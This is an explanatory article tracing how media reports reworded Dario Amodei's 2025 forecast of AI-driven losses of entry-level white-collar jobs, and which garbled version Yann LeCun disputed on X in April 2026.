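# How April 2026 news reports reworded Dario Amodei's job-loss forecast, and which version Yann LeCun rejected

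## The forecast as Axios published it in May 2025

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In May 2025 the American news site Axios published his warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In April 2026 the computer scientist Yann LeCun wrote on the social network X that Amodei was wrong. Several news outlets then reported that Amodei had forecast the loss of half of all tech jobs.

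LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a Paris startup where he is executive chairman. AMI Labs is working on "world models", systems meant to understand physics and plan ahead (Fortune, 2025). Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells large language models, which generate text by predicting the next word. Each man therefore has a commercial stake in his own view of what AI can do. They also disagree about much besides jobs. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quoted LeCun calling Amodei "completely deluded" over his sympathy for effective altruism, a philosophical movement preoccupied with the dangers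 of AI.

The forecast's wording determines whose jobs it covers. A first-year paralegal falls under the Axios forecast but not under a forecast about tech jobs, and the reverse is true of a programmer with twenty years' experience. "Tech jobs" could mean technical occupations, which include a bank's programmers, or jobs at technology companies, which include a software firm's payroll clerks but not the bank's programmers. Evidence against one version may therefore not count against another. People were still testing the Axios version more than a year later. When Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, Fortune (2026) compared his essay with the figures of May 2025.

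### The sentence and its parts

Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, and Mike Allen published Amodei's forecast on 28 May 2025 in the Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, under the headline "A white-collar bloodbath". Near the top they wrote that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs". In the same sentence they wrote that unemployment could "spike" to between 10 and 20 percent "in the next one to five years". Axios (2025) sent subscribers the same wording that day in its morning newsletter. VandeHei and Allen attribute the sentence to Amodei ("Amodei told us") but put no quotation marks around it, because it is their paraphrase of something he said in an interview at his San Francisco office.

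The people at risk in this sentence are entry-level white-collar workers, meaning those in first or junior office and professional jobs. VandeHei and Allen don't say where junior ends. A second-year analyst might qualify, and so might a 45-year-old newly retrained as a bookkeeper. Official statistics are little help. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, the household survey behind the American unemployment rate collects workers' industry, occupation, hours, usual earnings and union membership, but the list doesn't include seniority. Anyone testing the forecast therefore has to choose a stand-in, such as workers in their early twenties in certain occupations, and the result will depend partly on that choice.

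Technology is only one of the fields in Amodei's forecast. VandeHei and Allen report his fear of mass job losses "across technology, finance, law, consulting and other white-collar professions, especially entry-level gigs". The word "especially" implies that senior people are also in danger, though the column gives no number for them. The column's phrase "tech jobs" comes from Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, who was talking about "administrative, managerial and tech jobs for people under 30". A hasty reader could still think the forecast is mainly about programmers, because VandeHei and Allen also cite Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that Meta would soon have an AI able to code like a mid-level engineer, and mention that Microsoft laid off 6,000 people, many of them engineers. Neither item is part of Amodei's forecast.

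The sentence names no country, but it is most naturally read as being about American jobs, since the column opens with a warning to "the U.S. government and all of us". VandeHei later made this explicit in Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025), published that September, where the forecast covers "half of U.S. entry-level white-collar jobs".

"Half" is also ambiguous. It could mean half of the junior jobs that existed in May 2025, or half of those that employers would otherwise have been offering by 2030. It could also be a gross figure, which counts every job that disappears, or a net figure, which subtracts the new jobs that appear in the meantime. "Wipe out" suggests a gross figure, and VandeHei and Allen allow that AI, like earlier technologies, may create more jobs than it destroys in the long run. Gross losses are usually called displacement, meaning the loss of a particular job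 or task to a machine, whether or not the worker soon finds another.

The entrepreneur Mark Cuban was among the first to object. In a reply quoted that week in a CNN newsletter, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller*, he wrote that America once had more than two million secretaries, who were "the original white collar displacements", and that new companies built on AI would increase total employment. His argument conflicts with the unemployment figure but not with the "half", because total employment could rise even if half of all junior office jobs vanished. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, argued the opposite to CNN's Clare Duffy in *Why this leading AI CEO is warning*. He said that the economy has always created new jobs, but that intelligent machines will be able to do the new ones as well, and will probably learn them faster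 than people.

VandeHei and Allen also write that employers would first stop opening new positions, then stop filling vacancies, and then replace existing staff with AI agents (programs that carry out work on their own). If that happens in that order, much of the early harm would fall on graduates who can't get hired, and layoff counts would not include them.

The word "could" gives no probability, which makes the forecast hard to refute. If only a tenth of the jobs disappear, a forecaster who said that half could go was not strictly wrong. People repeating the forecast can also easily drop "could", which makes the claim stronger.

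The time span, counted from publication, runs from May 2026 to May 2030. VandeHei and Allen put it at the end of the sentence, beside the unemployment figure, so on a strict reading it applies only to unemployment. Most later reports applied it to the job losses as well. That reading makes more sense, because job losses that cause unemployment must happen before it or at the same time. It is unclear whether the losses would be complete within five years or only under way.

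The unemployment claim is a separate forecast, and the only part that can be checked directly against official statistics. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force, meaning people who have jobs or are looking for them, that is out of work. The American survey counts jobless people as unemployed only if they have actively looked for work in the previous four weeks and could start, with an exception for workers awaiting recall from a layoff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) put the rate at 4.2 percent for May 2025, or 7.2 million people according to UCB Journal's *The unemployment rate held at 4.2% in May*. With a labor force of the same size, 10 percent would mean about 17 million unemployed and 20 percent about 34 million.

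Either half of the forecast could come true without the other. A paralegal who loses her job to software and finds work at a hospital isn't unemployed. If she goes back to university and stops looking for work, she leaves the labor force and is no longer counted in the rate. A graduate searching for a first job counts as unemployed, though he hasn't lost one. Junior office jobs could therefore shrink a great deal while the rate hardly moved, and a deep recession could push the rate to 10 percent without AI.

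VandeHei and Allen also do not say how long the spike would last. Unemployment of 15 percent for six months would be a severe slump, but the same rate for a decade would be long-term mass unemployment, which LeCun says technology has never caused.

### What Amodei said in quotation marks

VandeHei and Allen do not quote Amodei saying "half", "entry-level" or a span of one to five years. The closest his quoted remarks come to a job-loss forecast is a scenario in which medicine has cured cancer, the budget balances, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". VandeHei and Allen call this "one very possible scenario" in his mind. The 20 percent matches the top of their unemployment range of 10 to 20 percent, but the only 10 percent in his quoted remarks is the growth rate.

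Taken literally, "20% of people don't have jobs" refers to the whole population, so it isn't an unemployment rate. According to UCB Journal, 59.7 percent of the population had jobs in May 2025 (the official measure covers people aged 16 and over), so about 40 percent already had none, most of them retired, studying, ill or looking after a family. Amodei can't have meant that this share would fall by half. He was surely using "people" loosely to mean the labor force, and the Axios paraphrase corrects the wording.

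The scenario also implies a large rise in productivity. Aaron Sojourner, a labor economist at the W. E. Upjohn Institute, told CNN that so much growth alongside so much unemployment would take "a 30% jump in labor productivity", the output from each hour of work. If unemployment rose from 4.2 to 20 percent in a labor force of constant size, about a sixth fewer people would be working. For output to grow by 10 percent in the same year, each remaining worker would have to produce nearly a third more, close to Sojourner's figure. If the job losses were spread over five years, productivity would have to rise by about 14 percent a year, still far above the 2 to 3 percent that Sojourner gave for the arrival of computers in the 1980s and 1990s.

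Some of Amodei's quoted remarks are firmer than the paraphrase. "Most of them are unaware that this is about to happen," he said, apparently of the lawmakers, executives and workers VandeHei and Allen had just described. It is unclear whether "this" meant the loss of half the jobs, the unemployment or something vaguer. He also said a shift would come in "as little as a couple of years or less", but he was referring to companies' move from using AI as an assistant to using it as a replacement.

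### How the wording changed within days

The first changes appeared the same morning in a Fortune article, *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs* (Morris, 2025). Morris kept "could" and "entry-level" but changed the span to "within five years", which drops the lower bound. Morris also presented the job losses as the cause of the unemployment, a link that the Axios sentence only suggests. A day later, SiliconANGLE's *AI set to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years* (2025) changed the estimate to a maximum, "up to half" of the jobs, and specified that the unemployment was American.

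On 29 May Amodei appeared on CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* (2025), where Cooper put both figures to him and asked how soon it might happen. Amodei gave no date. He said AI models had gone from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student in a couple of years. He worried about the impact, "particularly at the entry level", but said it was "hard to estimate". He said people would adapt, though perhaps not fast enough, and there might be "an adjustment period". He allowed that things might turn out all right, but thought it too optimistic to count on that. When Cooper read the cancer-and-unemployment scenario back to him, he replied that it was exactly what he had been getting to.

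Amodei accepted the 20 percent scenario on air and did not correct the other figures, which is decent evidence that VandeHei and Allen had paraphrased him fairly, though he did not repeat their numbers. The rush transcript does not cover everything he told Cooper. The next day CNN (2025) aired a clip of him calling the public's and politicians' lack of awareness "eerie", a remark missing from the evening transcript. He may have given figures in a passage that CNN cut. He later put the forecast in his own words more than once.

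CNN's journalists worded the forecast in several ways. Duffy wrote of unemployment rising to "as much as 20%", which she described as a fivefold increase in the American rate. Ramishah Maruf, in *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview*, gave the Axios time span near the top of her article but later changed it to "the near future", and she noted that Amodei had no exact timeline. In the newsletter that quoted Cuban, CNN wrote that half of all entry-level office jobs would disappear "sometime soon", maybe in the next couple of years. It also wrote that Amodei had "reiterated" the claim to Cooper, though the transcript only weakly supports that word. CNN correctly noted in the newsletter that he had cited no research for the 50 percent, which most other coverage didn't mention.

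On the morning of 30 May, the CNN anchor Erica Hill said the jobs could go "in a matter of a few years" and gave her own examples: paralegals, administrative assistants, payroll clerks and "even some postal workers". She gave only the 20 percent figure and left out the 10. Her guest, Duffy, dropped the "could", saying that people disagreed about the speed but that everybody more or less agreed "that this is going to happen at some point".

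The largest change was in the caption to CNN's video *AI entrepreneur warns of potential future job losses*. According to the caption, Amodei tells Cooper that AI could wipe out "all white collar entry level jobs". He makes no such claim in the transcript. The caption writer probably dropped "half of" when shortening "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", which doubled the forecast.

Axios itself later treated the limit to entry-level jobs as unimportant. In the September article, VandeHei wrote that Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, had said "almost the same thing" as Amodei that summer. Farley had said that AI "is going to replace literally half" of American white-collar workers, which covers every level of seniority. VandeHei and Allen had used "could" when they reported Amodei's forecast.

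## How Amodei reworded the forecast before April 2026

Amodei kept the limit to entry-level jobs, which VandeHei had treated as unimportant. He discussed the subject in at least seven interviews, talks and writings between September 2025 and January 2026, and is never quoted applying the "half" to anything beyond entry-level white-collar jobs. The verb, the time span and the unemployment figure did change. For most of those months, interviewers and reporters supplied the number, and he agreed with it or let it stand.

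### The interviews of autumn 2025

The BBC released a podcast interview with Amodei by the presenter Amol Rajan on 4 September. In the episode summary for the BBC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the producers wrote of the threat that language models "could pose to white-collar jobs". They left out "entry-level" and gave no share, deadline or unemployment rate, but the summary is in their words, not Amodei's.

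On 17 September VandeHei interviewed him on stage at an Axios conference in Washington. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) reports that Amodei said nobody can be sure of the outcome when something is growing exponentially, but that it was "likely enough to happen" that Anthropic felt a need to warn the world. This is the closest he came to putting a probability on the "could" of the May forecast, but it falls well short of one, because a thing can be likely enough to warn about without being likely. The opening summary of Entrepreneur's *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup* drops "enough" and describes him as calling the takeover of jobs "likely", though his full sentence appears further down. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, sounded surer than Amodei at the same event, speaking of the disruption "we expect in the next five years". The headline of Axios' *AI's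 ability to displace jobs is advancing quickly, Anthropic CEO says* (2025) also uses a softer verb, "displace", than the May column's "wipe out".

Anderson Cooper, who had questioned Amodei on CNN in May, interviewed him again for CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 16 November. The written version, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, paraphrases him as thinking that AI could "wipe out" half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and make unemployment "spike". It gives no unemployment rate, and Amodei's own quoted answer contains no number. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that he "stood by" the forecast and quoted it in the Axios wording, including unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. The two accounts are consistent if Cooper read out the Axios sentence, as he had done on CNN, and Amodei agreed to it.

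That answer was about three professions, and programmers were not among them. Rude Vulture's *AI Could Eliminate Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs* quotes him as saying that AI models are "already quite good at" a lot of what "entry-level consultants, lawyers, financial professionals" do. "Entry-level" applies to all three professions but appears only before the first, so quoting only the end of the phrase would make him seem to be warning lawyers at every level.

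Amodei then said that "without intervention" he could hardly imagine that there would not be "some significant job impact". This is a much weaker claim than the one Cooper was asking about. If law firms and banks hired a tenth fewer graduates, many people would call that a significant impact, though it is far less than half. The claim is also conditional, so it would not be wrong if governments or companies acted and junior jobs survived. Amodei applied the condition to the vaguer "job impact", but Rude Vulture applied it to the larger figure, writing that without intervention AI could wipe out half of these jobs.

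The interventions he had proposed in September would not have met the condition. He told the Axios audience that the government would probably have to "provide for people" during a transition, and that it might tax AI companies. These measures would help people who had already lost their jobs but would not stop employers from cutting jobs.

At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December, Amodei criticized people who compare AI to the internet or telecommunications and assume that "the market will figure it out". The quoted remarks include no figures. eWeek's *Anthropic Boss Warns AI Job Losses Are Coming* recaps his earlier warning as the loss of up to half of "all entry-level jobs". This wording omits "white-collar", so it also covers trainee cooks and warehouse packers.

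### Davos

In January 2026 Amodei appeared with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to the Forum's transcript, it was the moderator, *The Economist*'s editor-in-chief Zanny Minton Beddoes, who gave the number. She recalled Amodei saying that half of entry-level white-collar jobs "could be gone" within one to five years. She added that economists had found no discernible effect so far, and that the studies she knew attributed the rise in American unemployment to over-hiring after the pandemic. In the near term, Hassabis expected the usual pattern of some jobs being disrupted and better ones created, though he thought internships and junior jobs might begin to suffer that year.

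Asked whether it would take longer than he had thought, Amodei replied, "I have about the same view." He said he had never claimed that AI was already affecting the labor market in 2025. He thought there were now perhaps "just a little beginnings of it" in software and coding. He could foresee Anthropic itself needing fewer people, first "on the more junior end" and then "on the intermediate end".

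That remark goes beyond the Axios wording in one respect, because it includes intermediate staff at a technology company, who are not entry-level workers. But he was talking about one employer at some future date, and he did not say what share of jobs would be lost. The remark does suggest that he expects junior jobs to go first and the losses to continue beyond them.

Amodei kept the time span but made its starting point unclear. "One to five years as of six months ago, I would stick with that", he said, nearly eight months after the Axios column. Moments later he said that AI would overwhelm people's ability to adapt "somewhere between a year and five years" from then, which gives January 2027 to January 2031 instead of May 2026 to May 2030. The difference matters mainly at the near end, because the summer of 2026 falls within the earlier period but not the later one.

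Amodei gave an unemployment rate in a separate Davos interview with the *Wall Street Journal*; the panel did not discuss one. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* reports that he described a possible economy with 5 to 10 percent annual growth and 10 percent unemployment. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* reproduces the newspaper's report, which gives the same figures and includes the phrase "massive displacement in jobs".

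The new scenario, with 10 percent unemployment and 5 to 10 percent growth, is much milder than the one Amodei gave Axios in May, which combined 20 percent unemployment with 10 percent growth. If unemployment rose from 4.2 to 10 percent in a labor force of constant size, about 6 percent fewer people would be working. For output to grow by 5 to 10 percent in the same year, each worker would have to produce roughly 12 to 17 percent more. That is about half the increase the May scenario required, but still extraordinary. The new unemployment figure is consistent with the old forecast, because 10 percent is the bottom of the range he gave Axios, but it omits the frightening upper half of that range.

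### "Wipe out", "displace" and "disrupt"

Amodei wrote the forecast down himself in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI published on 26 January 2026. He states it three times, using "displace" once and "disrupt" twice. Recalling his 2025 warning, he writes that AI "could displace half" of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Later he refers to his prediction of "50% of entry level white collar jobs being disrupted" over the same period. In a footnote, he writes that he thinks AI "will disrupt 50%" of them in that time, with "will" in place of "could".

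By themselves, the verbs mean different things. If a job is wiped out, no one does it any more, and a displaced worker loses the job, but a disrupted job may still exist. For example, a junior accountant whose job is disrupted might stop entering figures and spend the day checking what a machine has entered, but she would still be employed. On that reading, half of all entry-level office jobs could be disrupted without anyone becoming unemployed, so the forecast would be far easier to fulfil.

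Amodei probably did not mean to weaken the forecast, however. Elsewhere in the essay he uses "disrupted" for farming, which once employed most Americans and now employs very few, and he uses both "displaced" and "disrupted" in one paragraph about workers who have to find a new field. The simplest explanation is that he treats the words as synonyms. Jeremy Kahn (2026) did too, reporting the prediction in *Fortune* with the verb "eliminated" in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Even so, anyone testing the essay's version first has to decide whether a changed job counts as disrupted.

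The essay gives no unemployment rate. It uses the range "10–20%" for a possible annual rate of economic growth. Readers who remember the Axios column could easily mistake this for the old unemployment figure.

The table separates what Amodei said or wrote from what others put to him.

| Occasion | Source | Jobs | Share | Verb | Time span | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios summit, September 2025 | Axios | Not specified | None | "Happen" | None from Amodei | None |
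| *60 Minutes*, November 2025 | CBS News | Entry-level consultants, lawyers, financial professionals | "Half" only in CBS's paraphrase | "Job impact" (CBS: "wipe out") | Five years, in CBS's paraphrase | A "spike", in CBS's paraphrase |
| Davos panel, January 2026 | World Economic Forum | Entry-level white-collar, in the moderator's words | Half, in the moderator's words | "Gone", in the moderator's words | One to five years | None |
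| Davos interview, January 2026 | PYMNTS | Whole economy | None | None | None | 10 percent |
| Essay, January 2026 | Amodei | Entry-level white-collar | Half, 50 percent | "Displace", "disrupt" | One to five years | None |

Amodei used a fourth verb, "replaced", when he spoke to Fox News. The Miami Herald quotes him as saying that "[e]ntry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems" and that he would not be surprised if "we start to see big effects" in one to five years. The essay's forecast is much more demanding because it gives that period for the disruption of half the jobs, not just for the start of the effects.

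### Why he gives two dates

In the essay, Amodei also predicts what AI will be able to do. He suspects that "powerful AI", which he says would be technically capable of "most or all jobs, not just entry level", will arrive in much less than five years. In the footnote he says it may be only one to two years away. If AI can do most or all jobs by 2028, it may seem odd to predict that only half of entry-level jobs will be lost by 2030 or 2031.

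His explanation is that companies adopt technology slowly. Even if AI could do its analysts' work, a bank would still have to buy the system, connect it to its records, satisfy its lawyers and reorganize its staff. Amodei, who says he talks to many businesses, writes that adoption "will take years" in some places. Both predictions can therefore be true, because AI could be able to do the work well before most employers use it. He thinks the delay will be shorter than most people expect, because businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology and because startups will either help the slow companies or put them out of business.

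This explanation fits the near end of his range less well. One year from the Axios column was May 2026, when powerful AI would not yet have existed on his own schedule, so the early losses would have to come from weaker systems. He argues that AI has been climbing "from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top", in coding from a mediocre programmer to a very strong one, so it should be good enough for junior work some time before it can do everything. This is also the essay's best reason for singling out entry-level jobs.

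Both predictions appear in one long sentence of the essay, so a hasty reader could easily merge them. Combining "50%" and "1–5 years" from the beginning with "not just entry level" from the middle produces a prediction that half of all jobs will disappear within five years. Amodei's most detailed example of AI's progress is software, so a reader who had dropped "entry-level" might well replace it with "tech".

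Amodei expects the losses to spread eventually. He describes how farm machinery first made farmers more productive, then did most of the work, and finally did nearly all of it, so people moved to factories and later to offices. In January 2026 he would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same course, though *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he changed his emphasis in May. Farmers could move because machines were still bad at most other things. AI is improving at finance, consulting and law all at once, so a graduate who can't find work in one field can't simply try another, and AI will probably be good at whatever new jobs appear. Its makers also find and fix its weaknesses within months, which removes the leftover tasks that usually keep people employed beside a machine.

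Some economists would answer with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can specialize in what it is relatively good at. Amodei accepts the principle but replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, the small costs of dealing with a human could cancel the gain, and the human's wage might be very low in any case. The second point is stronger, because comparative advantage implies that there will be something worth paying a person to do, but not that the pay will be enough to live on. Amodei is less sure about work that needs a human touch, and his evidence there, which includes his sister preferring Claude's bedside manner to her doctors', is thin.

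All this concerns the longer run. Amodei never attaches the 50 percent to it.

### Writing code and doing a programmer's job

The confusion with tech jobs most likely comes from his predictions about programming. In March 2025, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would soon write most code. By November, according to CBS News, Claude was helping to write 90 percent of Anthropic's code. At Davos, he said some Anthropic engineers no longer write code themselves, but edit what the model writes and "do the things around it".

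These are statements about tasks. An AI that writes 90 percent of a company's code has not taken 90 percent of its programming jobs, as the essay's arithmetic shows. If a machine does nine tenths of a job, the same workers can spend all their time on the remaining tenth and produce ten times as much. At 99 percent, they can produce a hundred times as much. Whether they keep their jobs depends on demand for the extra output. If demand for software rose tenfold, the company would need all of its programmers, but if it only doubled, a fifth of them would be enough. Once the machine does the whole job, people have no part left to do, so extra demand no longer helps them.

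Amodei draws the same distinction in a footnote, calling writing all the code and doing a software engineer's whole task "very different things". Engineers also test programs, manage files and cloud computers, and decide what to change in a product. Plenty of people without tech jobs also write some code. In CNN's summary of his May 2025 interview, republished by the Colorado station KRDO, he lists writing computer code among the skills for entry-level white-collar work in general, along with summarizing documents and compiling reports.

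Amodei does not say in any of these sources that half of all tech jobs will disappear. He came closest at Davos, where he guessed that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". This forecast covers the whole job at every level of seniority, and it is bolder than anything in the Axios column. But he was predicting what a model would be able to do, and he did not say how many engineers would lose their jobs.

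## The recirculated clip and LeCun's posts of April 2026

In April 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong* presented a forecast about half of all tech jobs as Amodei's own words. According to the article, he told Fox News that "50% of all tech jobs, entry-level lawyers, consultants, and finance professionals" would be "completely wiped out within 1–5 years".

Amodei probably never said the sentence. It reads like a caption that an X user wrote for an old video of him, and the video probably came from CBS, not Fox. Neither conclusion is certain. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and the Indian outlets that covered the quarrel don't name the person whose post LeCun answered. It is well established that LeCun attacked Amodei on 18 April, that a user then told him the interview was old, and that he stood by his criticism.

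### A quotation or a caption

The clip sentence is stronger than the Axios wording. It has "will" where VandeHei and Allen wrote "could", adds "completely", and omits the unemployment figure. "Entry-level" comes after the tech jobs and doesn't limit them, so the forecast covers senior tech jobs too. The sentence could also be read to mean that half of all tech jobs will disappear, along with every junior lawyer, every consultant and everyone in finance, but the writer presumably meant half of each group.

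Amodei rarely sounds this certain. On CNN he called the impact "hard to estimate". In his firmest version, a footnote in his January essay, he forecast that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which is a much weaker claim than completely wiping out half of all tech jobs. The numerals and the dash in "1–5 years" also suggest that someone typed the words as a caption, but this is weak evidence because a journalist transcribing speech might write the same thing.

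The order of the professions is better evidence. The sentence in the clip lists tech first, then law, consulting and finance. The Times of India's *Godfather of AI and Meta's most popular ex-employee Yann LeCun* describes a forecast about "entry-level tech, law, consulting and finance jobs", and Telecom Live's *Why Yann LeCun says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei knows nothing* lists the same four fields in the same order. 金融界's *AI业内人士交锋技术性失业，阿莫迪称50%白领岗位1-5年或被取代* (2026), a July item on a Chinese finance site, lists junior lawyers, consultants and finance workers in that order and puts "some" technical posts last.

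Amodei's own lists differ. He named consultants first on *60 Minutes* and finance first on Fox, and the Axios column lists technology, finance, law and consulting. The simplest explanation is that the journalists all worked from one written text, most likely the post on X. They could also have copied from each other, and the Chinese item carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party material.

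The Times of India puts "entry-level" before "tech", so the word limits all four fields. Perhaps the caption did too, and the magazine moved the word. Or perhaps the magazine printed the caption accurately, and the newspaper corrected it to match the older forecast, which it recounts later in the article. Without the original post, there is no way to tell whether the limit on tech jobs was dropped on X or by the magazine.

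### What Amodei told Fox News

Amodei gave Fox News an interview about jobs. ANI, an Indian news agency, published the fullest set of quotations on 19 May 2026 in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns of "serious employment crisis"*. He said that in two years AI had gone from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student "and reaching beyond that". He said it could already summarize a document, brainstorm and put together a financial report. He therefore worried about entry-level white-collar jobs in "finance, consulting, tech" and many similar areas.

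He expected AI to assist with this work at first and "before long" to replace the people doing it. The result might be "a serious employment crisis" as the supply of early-career jobs "starts to contract and dry up". He would not be surprised to see "big effects" in one to five years.

In these quotations, Amodei doesn't mention "50%" or lawyers. The tech jobs he worries about are entry-level. His time span is for big effects to begin showing, whereas in the clip sentence it is the deadline for the jobs to be gone. He also says it's "hard to predict the future", which is hard to reconcile with "will be completely wiped out".

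Much of the interview was about how to respond. Amodei said that chief executives, at AI companies and elsewhere, discussed the danger in private but that the message had not reached ordinary people or legislators. He didn't think anyone could stop "the AI bus", because even if "all six companies" stopped, China would win. He proposed measuring the effects, which Anthropic was doing through its Economic Index, teaching people to use AI, and perhaps eventually taxing companies like his own. Open Magazine's *AI Could Replace Entry-Level Jobs Soon, Warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* includes the same remarks but credits ANI for material, so it is not an independent source for them.

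On 20 April, the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* quoted Amodei as flatly telling Fox that entry-level jobs "will be replaced". This looks like a shortened version of the longer remark that ANI quotes, with "I worry" cut from the front. The Miami Herald also says he told Fox that most people are "unaware that this is about to happen". Axios had published those words in May 2025 as something he told VandeHei and Allen. He could have said them twice, but the writer more likely confused two interviews.

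Neither ANI nor the Miami Herald dates the Fox interview. An undated Fox News video page describes Amodei as urging lawmakers to "act now" to prevent job losses. The video may be of the same interview, though "act now" does not appear in any of the Fox remarks in ANI's report.

His wording suggests that the interview dates from late May or June 2025. On CNN on 29 May 2025 he made the same comparison with high school and college students, and Maruf's summary of that interview includes the same example of summarizing documents. By January 2026 he was guessing that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, so "smart college student" would have been an oddly modest description by then. But executives repeat stock phrases for months, so the interview could date from autumn 2025. If the earlier date is right, the interview was about a year old when ANI reported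 it as news.

### Fox News or *60 Minutes*

Press reports disagreed about the interview that prompted LeCun's posts. The Times of India and Telecom Live described it as a "recent" television interview. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026) reported that a user had told LeCun the comments came from an older one, and 金融界 dated the interview to the previous year. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East named Fox News but also reported that the user had called the clip six months old. These two details can't both be right if the Fox interview took place in late May 2025, because the clip would then have been nearly eleven months old.

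The other strong candidate is Anderson Cooper's *60 Minutes* interview, which CBS broadcast on 16 November 2025, five months before LeCun's post. The table compares both interviews with the sentence in the clip.

| | Clip sentence | *60 Minutes* | Fox News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs | 50 percent | Half, in CBS's paraphrase | None quoted |
| Tech | All tech jobs | Not among the professions quoted | Entry-level tech jobs |
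| Law | Entry-level lawyers | Entry-level lawyers | Not quoted |
| Consulting and finance | Both | Both | Both |
| Verb | "Completely wiped out" | "Wipe out", in CBS's paraphrase | "Replaced" |
| Time span | One to five years | Five years, in CBS's paraphrase | One to five years, for "big effects" |
| Age on 18 April 2026 | Six months, according to a user on X | Five months | Nearly eleven months, if from late May 2025 |

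The clip's age alone doesn't settle the question, because a user on X might have been guessing and several of Amodei's other appearances were about as close to six months old. He spoke to the BBC and at the Axios conference in September, and at the DealBook Summit in December. But none of his known remarks there combines "half" with a list of professions, as the *60 Minutes* exchange does.

The *60 Minutes* interview would also explain how the sentence came about. Someone summarizing the exchange in one line could easily have merged CBS News's paraphrase with the professions in Amodei's answer and attributed the result to him. In July 2026, Fortune was still associating entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts with what he had told *60 Minutes*.

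The mention of tech jobs remains unexplained. A caption writer might have added it because CBS also reported how much of Anthropic's code Claude was helping to write, but this is a guess. The best argument for Fox is that Amodei did mention tech there, along with a span of one to five years.

The Fox interview was also circulating at the time. The Miami Herald article, published two days after LeCun's post, quotes an X post in which Emily Galvin-Almanza, an attorney who runs the nonprofit Partners for Justice, replied to the interview. The Miami Herald took the quotation from another website, The Cool Down. Galvin-Almanza asked how employers would have experienced people in five or ten years if they hired no juniors now, so she at least did not take the interview to be about all tech jobs.

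This circulation supports Fox as the source of the clip, but it would equally explain a mistaken credit, because a journalist trying to identify an unlabelled video of Amodei talking about jobs would quickly have found the Fox interview. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East is not very careful elsewhere in the article, where it calls Paul Krugman a "1998 Nobel Prize-winning economist", though he won in 2008. *60 Minutes* is therefore the more likely source, but not by much. If the Fox interview turned out to date from October 2025, the two would be about equally likely.

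### What LeCun wrote

Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun’s Labor Market Warning* (2026) dates LeCun's first post to 18 April. "Dario is wrong," he wrote, adding that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions on the labor market". He then wrote, "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic," referring to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

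LeCun wrote that people should listen instead to economists who had spent their careers on the subject. The Times of India lists the five he recommended: Philippe Aghion, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu, Andrew McAfee and David Autor. Aghion and Acemoglu are Nobel laureates. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book about digital technology and work.

A user then pointed out that the clip was old, and LeCun replied, "It's still wrong, destructive, and dangerous." Business Today had published this reply by early afternoon on 19 April in India, so he wrote it within a day of the first post. "Still" suggests that he accepted the correction about the date but thought it made no difference. In calling the claim "destructive" and "dangerous", he was objecting to the effect of saying such things in public, and he would presumably object even if the number were smaller.

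MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes several more replies without dating them. One user defended Amodei by citing Krugman's prediction that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. LeCun answered that one laureate's mistake about one thing doesn't make all economists wrong. His reasoning is fair, but the example is awkward for him because Krugman misjudged the economic effect of a new technology, the subject on which LeCun wanted people to trust economists.

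Another user argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace human agency. LeCun replied that throughout the history of technology, people had become more productive and some professions had been "progressively displaced or eliminated", but this had "never caused long-term mass unemployment". He called AI "just another technological revolution" and said people like Amodei were wrong to present it as different in kind. He repeated this view in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), published on 4 May, calling AI "just another set of tools that makes us more efficient".

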